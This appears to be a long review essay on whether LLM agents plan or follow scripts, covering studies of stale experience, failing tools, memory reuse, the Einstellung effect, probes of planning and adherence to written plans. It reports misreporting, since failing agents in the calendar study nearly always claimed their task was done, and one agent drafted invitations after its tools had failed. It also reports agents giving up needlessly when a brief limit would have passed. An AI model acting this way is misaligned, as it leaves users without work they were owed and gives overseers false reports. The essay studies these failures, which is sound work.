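The model could use a solution when researchers pointed it out. Putting the solution in the prompt on Terminal-Bench raised success from 44.5% to 76.3%. On SWE-Bench, the model used the solution file in only 7% of attempts, even when the file was named `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md`.

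Engländer and colleagues also considered whether the agents suspected a trap. For attempts where the agent saw the solution but didn't use it, they had another model read the reasoning that followed each sighting. It found no case of an agent rejecting the solution as suspicious, and on SWE-Bench more than 96% of these attempts never mentioned the solution. Reasoning can omit what influenced an agent, so the agents may still have wanted to avoid cheating. But gpt-oss-120b's use of the file on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53% when it was asked, on first seeing the file, whether anything it had observed might be relevant.

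The researchers call the missing ability environmental curiosity, which means recognising and investigating something unexpected but relevant. We would expect an agent to lack it if the agent looks only for the information its next step requires. A planner could also ignore the file if it already had a method it expected to work, since looking around takes time. That explanation is less convincing for tasks the agent went on to fail.

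How often agents used the planted solutions depended on their reasoning effort, tools and training. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased use on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. Giving agents a dedicated file editor improved their overall success on SWE-Bench but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Narrow training similarly made an agent better at the usual method but less likely to use anything else. On AppWorld, a model trained on examples from AppWorld itself solved 44% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 35% for a model trained on a wider range of terminal tasks. But over ten attempts, it used the planted solution at least once on only 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the broadly trained model.

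### Newer models and changes without an error message

Singh and colleagues did not test any Claude or GPT-6 models, so their scores do not show how the best agents of late 2026 handle novelty in their environment. Tests of newer models change the surroundings in other ways.

Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, interrupted agents that were filing a report in GitLab, a system that programmers use to store code and track problems. For example, GitLab might refuse requests for a few seconds, or a reply might get lost. In the later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case that had a result. But these cases were easy for a script with branches, because the prompt supplied the text of the report, waiting and retrying was often the right response, and the harness handled some of the recovery automatically.

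Gupta also found that advice could make agents give up. One message listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked. In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini succeeded after a neutral reminder but failed after this advice. Each time, the obstacle was a limit that would have passed within five seconds, but the agent made no further tool calls. In an earlier experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol showed the same pattern in 17 cases, all during bursts of server errors, and the reverse never happened. The instruction to report may have caused these failures, but the advice also differed from the reminder in other ways.

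Agents have more trouble with false information that produces no error. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed, added or falsified information in users' requests, procedures, earlier context and tool descriptions. Ten models lost an average of 22% of their score on one set of tasks and 26% on another. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 6% and 13%. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak.

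For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, giving a tool a false description reduced success by 21 points, whereas removing a tool reduced it by only 5. The numbers of tasks were small, but a plausible explanation is that a missing tool is obvious, while a misdescribed one still runs. Xu, Han and colleagues also read 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks it had solved before the change. In 27, the agent never wrote that anything might be wrong. An agent planning toward a goal would also go wrong with false information, so these failures are clearer evidence that the agent didn't check its assumptions than that it followed a script.

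Agents handle changes better when their task includes looking for them. In *RoboThink* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 watches a robot and describes how its movements drift off course, so that a separate control program can correct them. The program had trained only with drifts that stayed constant during an attempt. When the drift reversed partway through, the descriptions raised the success rate from 9% to 71%. Opus 5.5 was already looking for drift, whereas Ana's assistant had to suspect a change while doing something else.

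*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) relies more on agents to notice a change themselves. The agent sees a series of cases and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines which action is best, and the agent can learn the rule by testing cases of its own. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One factor stops mattering and another replaces it, while a third has the opposite effect from before. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62.

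Six of the eight models had learned enough of the first rule for a change to lower their scores. Their scores fell by 27 points on average as soon as the rule changed, and ended 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. But GPT-6 Sol's overall score was about the same when the rule never changed, so much of its difficulty was in learning a rule at all. Making agents run more tests raised the average number of different tests from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by two points.

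Recovery may have been incomplete because the agents were planning from an outdated belief, not because they were following a script. In 36% of the eligible runs, an agent described the same rule before and after the change. The agents also noticed a new factor more readily than a reversal in an old factor's effect.

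## What agents do when their own experience goes out of date

The agents that Singh and colleagues tested got their assumptions from training, but an agent can also learn a script from its own experience. After it books a meeting, the call that worked stays in its prompt or its notes, and it can reuse that call for the next meeting with a new title and guests. The experiment with the calendar agent that kept writing "attendees" was part of a larger study of this situation.

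### Services that change without notice

Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. Some differences appear in the tool definition that the agent receives with every request, such as whether the calendar takes an end time or a length in minutes. Others change only what a number means, so that priority 1 is the highest in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other. Real software also varies in this way. Across the reference documentation and two connectors for Todoist, a to-do app, the highest priority is sometimes 1 and sometimes 4.

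The services always reply that they have accepted a request in the old form, but they ignore the field they don't recognise or interpret the number in the new way. The agent can still find out what happened, because one tool searches the current documentation and others show the event or task as the service stored it.

Each trial with experience begins with a task that the agent itself has to complete correctly. The final task follows in the same conversation, either on the same version of the service (valid experience) or on the other version (outdated experience). A third group of agents gets only the final task. The study tests every change in both directions, so the valid and outdated groups differ only in the version they learned on. It covers six models and 12,624 trials.

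| Where the agent could read about the current version | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| New field or value in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| New field or value only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| New meaning of a number only in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| New meaning of a number nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Experience was most useful in the last row, where the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning. Agents without experience had to guess, while those with valid experience always succeeded. After a change, agents with the same experience did far worse than agents with none.

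Experienced agents had largely stopped searching the documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before making its first change. At most 6% of experienced agents did so in any of these conditions, whether their experience was valid or outdated. In 347 of the 348 failures with outdated experience and complete documentation, the agent ended by reporting that the task was done.

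### Copying a call and pursuing a result

A planner could have made some of these mistakes. If a user has just explained that priority 4 is the highest, and the documentation doesn't contradict this, writing 4 again is sensible. The fall from 63% to 23% is therefore weak evidence that the agents were following a script.

The 49% in the first row is harder to excuse because those agents had the new field or value in their prompts. One agent noticed that the calendar tool's definition no longer listed the field for an event's length, but wrote, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Agents also copied details that the task left open. When only the documentation described the fields, experienced agents always wrote the start time in the format they had used before, while 77% of agents without experience chose that format.

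More experience made agents less likely to succeed after a change. Their success rate was 46% with one earlier task, 33% with three and 26% with ten. Script theory suggests this pattern, since an agent that has recently handled similar cases should more readily take the usual events for granted.

But agents that checked their results still pursued the goal of the task. With complete documentation and full tool definitions, agents made an outdated call and then checked what the service had stored in 97 runs, and 94 of those runs succeeded. In another 184 runs, they made an outdated call and did not check, and 183 of those failed. Qwen3.8-Flash made an outdated first call in 88% of its runs but always checked the result, and it succeeded every time. MiniMax-M3 never checked and succeeded in 5% of its runs. Qwen seems to have copied the outdated call by rote while still working toward the outcome.

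Agents can pick up the habit of checking by copying an example. In one condition, the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the stored result. After a change, agents checked their own work in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. When the researchers removed that step, agents checked in 17% of runs and succeeded in 58%. An agent's correction after a check is better evidence of a goal than the check itself, because the correction depends on what the agent finds.

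Xu and colleagues also tested other ways of storing the experience, on tasks that the agents could hardly do without it. Outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 percentage points when it remained in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent kept it as notes or as a reusable program. Agents with notes looked up the documentation more often, but the researchers did not test whether this explains the difference.

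### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that something has changed. The researchers tried this and several other additions, each time with outdated experience in the conversation.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task, complete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| New version number and update notice | 50% | not tested | 3.9 |
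| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | not tested | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the user's message | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |
| Service returns the stored result after every change | 79% | not tested | 4.6 |

The effect of an instruction to read the documentation depended heavily on where it was placed. When it was in the system prompt, agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. They seem to have treated it as something they had already done. When it was in the user's message, it worked almost perfectly if the documentation contained the answer. But it also added work when nothing had changed, raising the number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%.

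When the documentation was incomplete, checking the result still worked, but it took 10.6 calls per task, compared with 3.1 for an agent whose experience was still valid. Having the service return the stored result took fewer calls but was less reliable. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the wrong result and did not try again to change it. An outdated belief cannot easily explain those cases, because the reply to the agent's own call contained the correct information.

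These services were small, each change affected a single detail, and the agents ran in a very simple harness. The six models did not include the strongest of late 2026. The study is good evidence that success can make an agent stop checking, but the rates could be quite different for the best agents in a harness that checks results by default.

### Tools that stop working partway through

Agents don't always change their routine after an error message. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the paper's main test, an agent handles 90 scheduling requests in one session, with three groups of tools (A, B and C) for finding a free time. All three groups do the same job, but only one works at any moment, and the other two return only a failure message.

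Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three branches. A works again in one, B continues to work in another, and C works for the first time in the third. After 25 more requests, the B branch ends and the other two each split into three. A run can also stop at three places before this second split, so there are nine possible endings. Because the branches start from the same saved history, comparing them separates the effect of a change from the effects of a long session.

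The accuracy measure multiplies the share of calls that went to the working group in each stretch of 25 requests:

accuracy = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

An agent that makes 80% of its slot-finding calls to the working group in one stretch and 50% in the next scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it never uses the working group in any one stretch, its whole score is zero.

| Model | Stretches with one fixed routine | Requests completed when C first worked | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, told to switch after a failure |
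|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The second column gives the completion rate after a switch directly from B to C. A fixed routine means the agent used the same combination of groups for every request in a stretch.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro settled on the tools in group A at the start and never switched. When group C became the one that worked, the agent tried two tools from A, wrote "All failed", took a possible time from a tool meant for comparing time zones and drafted the invitation anyway. It did the same for all 25 requests in that stretch, changing only the names and dates. Script theory predicts that an agent will leave a failed step unrepaired in this way. The tools reported a failure each time, so a lack of error messages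 cannot explain the behavior.

GPT-5.5 scored low for a different reason. It usually found the working group but also kept calling tools from the others, including ones that had stopped working. Ye points out that this duplication can help when tools are unreliable, since a request succeeds if any of them works. After many failures in a row, the extra calls are mostly wasted. Both this hedging and DeepSeek's rigidity lower the accuracy score, so it has to be read alongside the completion rate. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 also used several groups when C first worked, but it made 97% of its calls to A when A became reliable again.

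GPT-5.5's habit depended partly on how the tool groups were described. In a test with five groups of cloud storage tools, it called all five for each request when the descriptions presented them as complementary parts of one service, but about one per request when the descriptions presented them as competing providers.

The last column of the table shows the effect of telling agents to reuse the tool that last succeeded, switch groups as soon as one fails, and avoid mixing groups. For GPT-5.5, much of the improvement probably came from dropping the extra calls. DeepSeek's improvement is more informative because it shows that the model could switch but had not done so unprompted. On one path through the branches, 9 of its 16 ordinary runs hardly used the working group in the final stretch, while none of its runs with the instruction did that badly. MiMo and Gemini barely improved, which suggests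 that knowing the right strategy was not enough for them to carry it out.

Ye also replaced the bare failure message with a notice that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek scored about the same as before, but this check covered only a few runs.

### The Einstellung effect

People also get stuck on methods that used to work. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of problems about measuring water with three jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, you can measure 100 units by filling the second jar and pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third twice. After several problems with this solution, Luchins gave them one that also had a much shorter solution, and most people missed it. A later problem could be solved only by the short method, and many people said it was impossible. People who had not practiced the long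 method solved it quickly. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect.

Luchins believed that the amount of practice made no difference after the first problem. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this with 81 students, who did between 0 and 40 practice problems. Of the students who had no practice, 95% solved the problem that required the short method, compared with 43% of those who did 40 practice problems. Agents in the calendar study likewise did worse after ten earlier tasks than after one. Some rats also keep pressing a lever for food after long training, even when they no longer want the food.

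Expertise doesn't prevent the effect. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed expert chess players a position with a well-known way to win and a shorter, less familiar one. The players found the well-known solution and said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by the same researchers, reports that half of the International Masters found the shorter win, compared with 18% of the lower-ranked Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, who rank lower still. When the researchers moved a piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, all of them found the shorter one.

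The effect has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that 8 of 17 experts chose a familiar move when it was good but not the best, and none chose it when it was a blunder. Agents that looked at their stored event also usually abandoned the old method, but nothing these experts did resembles DeepSeek's long run of failures with group A.

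Agents resemble people only in what they do. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the two share a mechanism, and they have not established why agents stop checking. One clear difference is that the agents' experience was text in their prompts, so they worked normally in a new session without it, whereas nobody can remove 40 practice problems from a student's memory.

### When is it worth checking?

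Bilalić and colleagues describe the Einstellung effect as the downside of a mechanism that normally saves effort. Reuse saves agents effort too, because most tools work the same way today as they did yesterday. An agent that read the documentation before every call would be slower and more expensive, so one that doesn't check may still be pursuing its goal.

Suppose that a check costs *c*, the tool has changed with probability *p*, the check lets the agent avoid a fraction *d* of the resulting failures, and an unnoticed failure costs *L*. Checking is worthwhile if

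*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana's assistant can read the calendar's documentation with one model call, and that doing so always prevents the failure (*d* = 1). Suppose also that a meeting without guests is as bad for Ana as using 50 extra calls.

- If there is a 1 in 200 chance that the calendar has changed, skipping the check costs 0.25 calls on average, so the assistant should reuse what worked.
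- If the chance is 1 in 10, skipping the check costs 5 calls on average, so the assistant should check.
- If the assistant is sending money and a mistake costs as much as 5,000 calls, it should check even when the chance is 1 in 200, because the expected loss is 25 calls.

If the documentation does not mention the change, *d* is zero and reading it is never worth the cost.

By this standard, it was reasonable for the agents in the calendar study to reuse a call when nothing suggested a change. It was much less reasonable when the new field was already in the prompt, because reading it took almost no effort. An update notice should also have raised the agents' estimate of *p*, yet it increased success by only four points. An agent that was weighing the effort of a check against the risk of failure should have responded more strongly to the notice.

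Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, tested memory reuse on a larger scale, with simulated payment, email, phone and other apps whose data changed between sessions. In their example, an agent remembers whom to pay for a particular phone number. The number then passes to somebody else, and the agent sends the next payment to the wrong person. On the 700 main tasks, an agent that reused its memories without checking them succeeded 83% of the time when nothing had changed and 18% of the time after a change. An agent with no memory succeeded 69% of the time after a change. On the tasks that consisted only of actions, the agent with unchecked memories acted on the wrong target 143 times after a change, for instance by paying or messaging the wrong person, while the agent without memory did so once.

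Their alternative stores the facts behind each remembered answer, such as which contact the phone number belonged to, and looks them up again before using the answer. It succeeded 71% of the time after a change and 81% when nothing had changed. After a change, each success cost about a quarter less than it did when every task was solved from scratch. This kind of memory keeps part of the reason for each step, which a script follower lacks when a step has to change. But the harness compares the old and new facts using ordinary code, so the improvement does not show that the model itself checks its assumptions. In a separate simulation, checking no longer saved anything when an answer depended on many records, because looking them all up again took as much work as solving the task afresh.

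*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested which memories agents check when they can't check them all. It covered 16 models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. In the main scenario, the agent inherited six short memories about a business and could look up the sources of two before making a decision. According to one memory, a discount had driven customers away and the company must not repeat it, but a newer record had withdrawn this rule. Agents checked that memory's source about a fifth of the time. When the rule was out of date, about three quarters of their decisions still followed it.

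The agents could use the correction once they had it. When Nakayashiki spent one of the two checks on the outdated rule, the number of decisions that agreed with the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a later experiment, agents allowed four checks chose to look up the rule 89% of the time. When agents had only two checks, adding one sentence that told them to prioritize memories that limited one of their options brought nearly all their decisions into line with the current record.

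## Whether agents look ahead and carry out their plans

If Ana's assistant plans ahead when arranging her meeting, it should have some idea of the later steps before it takes the first, and that idea should affect what it does. An agent's success or failure after a change is only indirect evidence of planning ahead, so some researchers have looked inside models for signs of later steps, and others have compared agents' written plans with what the agents do next.

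Finding a representation of a future step inside a model doesn't prove that the model plans, because scripts contain future steps too. An assistant that books meetings by rote could already represent "invite Ben" while it is still choosing a room. These representations would be better evidence of planning if they changed with the goal and controlled the agent's actions.

### Finding a way through a grid

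In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on a grid. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from empty rooms to mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The prompt asked it to take as few steps as possible, so the researchers could use a search algorithm to check whether each move was on a shortest route.

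The model made 97% of its moves correctly on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. The researchers also rotated or reflected the grids, exchanged rows with columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This counts against a script tied to one direction, such as always heading for the lower right corner. But the test could miss a habit that helped on some grids and hurt equally on others.

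Arghal and colleagues also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were off the shortest route, and 75% of those headed toward the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key, a small difference for about 100 pairs of runs.

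The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games that keys bring progress. If so, it was following a fragment of a script in which it takes a key whenever there is one. However, the prompt also explained what keys do and told the model to fetch one first if a door blocked its path, so those instructions may have drawn it to keys. A planner might also take a key if the route past it was as short as any other. The detours are better evidence of a script, because they made the route longer and the model could see that there was no door.

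### Reading future moves from a model's activity

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to predict something from these numbers. Arghal and colleagues trained one to predict what each square of the grid contained, given the square's coordinates and the activations at the end of the prompt. If a probe works on grids it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about the layout.

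The probe classified roughly 70% of squares correctly. It located walls imprecisely but the goal well, and its predicted goal location was on average less than two steps from the actual goal, even on the largest grids. A simpler probe, which only added up weighted activations, reached 39% accuracy on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 76% for the main probe.

The researchers treated the resulting map as the model's belief about the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map. They concluded that many mistakes came from an inaccurate belief about the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal. But the map also contains the probe's errors. Depending on the size of the grid, between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the map were right on the real grid, so the model often had information that the probe couldn't recover. With only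 four possible moves, some mistakes would also match an inaccurate map by chance.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out each move from the one before.

| Activations from | First move correct | First five moves all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's written reasoning | 41.5% | 7.3% |
| After it | 66.5% | lower than before reasoning |
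| Random guessing | 25% | 0.1% |

The activations therefore contained some information about moves beyond the next one, but random guessing is a weak baseline. Routes often run straight for several squares, so a probe could beat that baseline by predicting the same direction for every move.

Reasoning made the next move easier to predict but longer sequences harder to predict. It also lowered the accuracy of the map from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid toward choosing its next action. The probes used only the last three tokens, but the model could still refer back to the grid and its written reasoning, so it may not have lost anything it needed.

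None of this shows that the model uses the information the probes find. If the goal is up and to the right, activations that record only this direction would let a probe predict several moves, even if the model chose each move separately. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal on a grid so that a different move became best. They then ran the model on one version of the grid while copying in activations from the other. Copying a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Copying every layer changed it every time, but only at the points where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Copying where the model reads the grid amounts to showing it the other grid, and copying just before the answer amounts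 to giving it a finished decision, so neither result shows that the model was using a plan for later moves.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar difference between reading activations and changing them. A probe on the activations at the last few tokens of an agent's reasoning could predict fairly well how firmly the agent had settled on an action. But when the researchers nudged those activations toward a chosen action, the agent took it in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random nudge. Replacing the activations at all of those tokens with ones from another run produced that run's action in 20.8% of cases. The researchers knew of no nudge that reliably worked on this model, so the low rate after nudging may be due to the method.

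### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence that a model uses a plan comes from poetry. A model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet could improvise until it reaches the end and then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write toward it.

In 2025, Anthropic studied whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the year before, plans ahead when writing rhyming lines. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's activity represented the word "rabbit" before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed this word and inserted another, the model ended the line differently. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing the planned word changed what the model wrote. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the change worked only when made at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

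Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the whole experiment, because the model and the tool for interpreting it were private. *Planning or Improvisation?* describes an attempt on open models that gave a different result. When the researchers pushed a model toward a chosen word throughout the second line, the word appeared in 1,545 lines, and in 1,540 of them it was the first word. The push affected only the next word and never changed the rhyme.

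Other open models do seem to choose rhymes early. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which tested models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the activity that represented the rhyme at the end of the first line changed the final word of the second. *What’s the plan?* (2026) reports similar effects on rhymes and answers to questions, though they were weaker in smaller models.

For planning, *What's the plan?* requires both choosing the last word early and "backward planning", in which the intended ending affects the words that lead up to it. Someone who has decided to end on "rabbit" may first mention hunger or a garden so that the rabbit makes sense.

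In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, researchers tested this by pushing a model toward a new rhyme while it wrote most of a line. They then stopped pushing and had the model supply the last word. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% when it had written the line without interference. The words written during the push therefore made some difference. But while the researchers were pushing, the new rhyme was just as likely after words written for the old rhyme as after words written for the new one. This suggests that the model did little to prepare for the ending it had chosen.

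A model may also not need to choose a rhyme early, because it can look back at the first line when it reaches the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested two places that might hold the rhyme information, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. The researchers copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme into each place. In some cases, the place that controlled the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break, as expected if the model had prepared for the next line. Other models relied on the last word throughout, which is compatible with improvising.

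Some language models therefore choose an ending before they write the words that lead to it, although they learned to write one token at a time. This removes one reason to think they can only replay sequences. But a rhyme is only a few words away, while an agent's plan may cover dozens of tool calls whose results the model cannot know in advance.

### How far ahead models look

In the small models that researchers have studied, a model's activations quickly become less useful for predicting its output further ahead. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of random British adults. Each model wrote sequences of 60 guesses, starting from 69 different heights. They then used the activations at each point in a sequence to predict later guesses. The predictions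 were much less accurate for guesses further ahead.

They also improved as the list grew. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three guesses, the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation in one model's later guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes's rule. A prompt written by a person differs from the text a model would write itself, so the model is unsure at first which continuation fits. It starts with a plan based largely on what is usual for such tasks. As its own text accumulates, it becomes more certain and the plan shifts, so its early activity is a poor guide to what it writes later. The "false first steps" in the title are the parts of the answer that the model writes before the plan settles.

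A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the models may have started to repeat themselves, because the researchers had turned off the randomness in how the models chose numbers. A repeating list is easy to predict even if the model plans nothing. The predictions also used thousands of activations to fit only 69 lists, which makes a close fit easier to obtain.

A second experiment tested whether early answers are biased. The models saw 64 numbers drawn at random around a hidden average and had to continue the list. When the average was 10, the first number that Llama, the 8-billion-parameter model, added was −1.9 on average. When Llama continued from 64 numbers of its own, the first number it added was 9.4 on average. This fits the theory, but across the seven averages tested, continuing from its own numbers brought Llama significantly closer to the true average in three cases and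 took it significantly further away in two. The other model, Qwen, showed no significant difference in any case. The researchers did not change the activations in either experiment, so neither shows that the models used a plan.

Looking ahead is also harder when part of the surroundings is hidden. Arghal and colleagues covered their grids with fog that cleared as the agent moved. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its path, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from 2025, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the next step and rarely about where they had been. The newest models have since done far better in games with unknown rules, so they may no longer have this weakness.

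### Do agents follow the plans they write?

An agent can write down a plan instead of keeping it in its activations. The plan then stays in the prompt, where the model can use it to choose each action. It is easier to test whether the model uses a written plan than whether it holds one in its activations.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models choose one of four ways of planning and then write a plan.

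- **Predefined:** the agent fixes all the steps in advance and does not change them.
- **Sequential:** it takes one step at a time and may revise the rest after each result.
- **Hierarchical:** it divides the task into subgoals, and those into smaller ones.
- **Search:** it compares several competing plans and chooses one.

The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. In one condition, an ordinary agent that alternates reasoning with actions received the plan in its prompt. A program then checked whether all the plan steps it could match to actions had happened in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

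Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest result among the three models. ALFWorld is the household game described earlier, Mind2Web and WebArena test agents on websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs.

| Tasks | All plans kept in order | Plans of 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
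| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Agents followed between 12.1% and 67.9% of their plans, depending on the model and the tasks. They were usually less likely to follow longer plans, partly because each added step is another chance to deviate. If each step had an independent 85% chance of appearing in order, an agent would follow 44% of five-step plans but only 23% of nine-step plans. On ALFWorld, the rate fell more steeply than this. Many of the long plans there were hierarchical, and agents rarely followed those.

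The rates are also approximate, because even people find it hard to say whether an agent has followed a loosely worded plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld attempts and agreed on only 71. After allowing for chance, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement with each of them was about the same.

The quality of a plan was also only weakly related to success. Another model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and these scores correlated with success at 0.18 at most. We would expect a stronger correlation if the plans controlled the agents' actions, but most plans scored well, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary little.

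### Is leaving a plan a mistake?

An agent may depart from its plan because it has forgotten the plan, fallen back on a routine, or found a good reason to change course. On ALFWorld, for example, the agent writes its plan before it has located the objects. If it plans to take a tomato from the fridge but the tomato is on the countertop, it should depart from the plan.

The check by Oota and colleagues doesn't separate these cases. Their program compared the agent's actions with the plan as first written, although sequential plans are supposed to change after new results. An agent that revised its plan sensibly could therefore count as having abandoned it.

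Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, varied the plan they gave to agents to see how the agents would respond. They studied 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software bugs. The plan came from the researchers rather than the agent. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. In other attempts, the researchers removed the plan, left out or added stages, changed their order, or repeated the plan every five steps.

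They scored how closely each attempt followed the plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned stages that occur, and order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds stages of its own. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1. Its compliance is the cube root of their product, or about 0.63.

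Some of the behaviour looks like a script learned in training. Without any plan, Devstral-small went through the standard stages in most attempts, while two DeepSeek models tended only to find the code and change it. When given a plan that put the fix before reproducing the bug, Devstral usually reproduced the bug first anyway. Reproducing it first may also have been the better order, since it helps to confirm where the bug is.

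Other departures look more like planning. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction stage for easy bugs and followed the plan more closely for hard ones. The descriptions of the easy bugs probably already showed where the problem was. GPT-5 mini's failed attempts followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though this could be chance. For Devstral and DeepSeek-R1, successful attempts followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones.

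Still other departures from the plan were probably lapses. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. The reminder contained nothing new, so the models must have been failing to follow instructions they already had. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan has less effect on a model as error messages, file contents and earlier reasoning accumulate after it.

Following a plan can also do harm. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers examined, the standard plan led the agent to write a faulty test, and the agent then kept changing the code without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers warn that the agent may have seen the correct fix in training, in which case fixing the bug involved less planning than it appears to.

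An incomplete plan generally hurt agents' performance more than having no plan, so the content of a plan does affect what agents do. DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped the most, but often because it began to write its tool calls in the wrong format, which has little to do with planning.

### Does enforcing a plan help?

Oota and colleagues also built a separate harness for each way of planning. These harnesses give the agent its steps or subgoals one at a time, or run competing plans separately, instead of leaving the whole plan in the prompt. The best harness raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. On SWE-bench Verified, the best result rose from 0.36 to 0.44.

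The first figure might suggest that DeepSeek succeeded almost twice as often once it had to follow its plan. But the 0.92 comes from using search on every task, whatever kind of plan the model would have chosen. These are all its ALFWorld results:

| How DeepSeek-V4 worked | Success |
|---|---|
| No plan | 0.44 |
| Its own plan in the prompt | 0.48 |
| Three attempts without a plan, with a judge choosing one | 0.53 |
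| Predefined plan, no changes allowed | 0.56 |
| Sequential plan, revised along the way | 0.63 |
| Whichever way of planning it chose | 0.72 |
| Hierarchical plan | 0.84 |
| Search | 0.92 |

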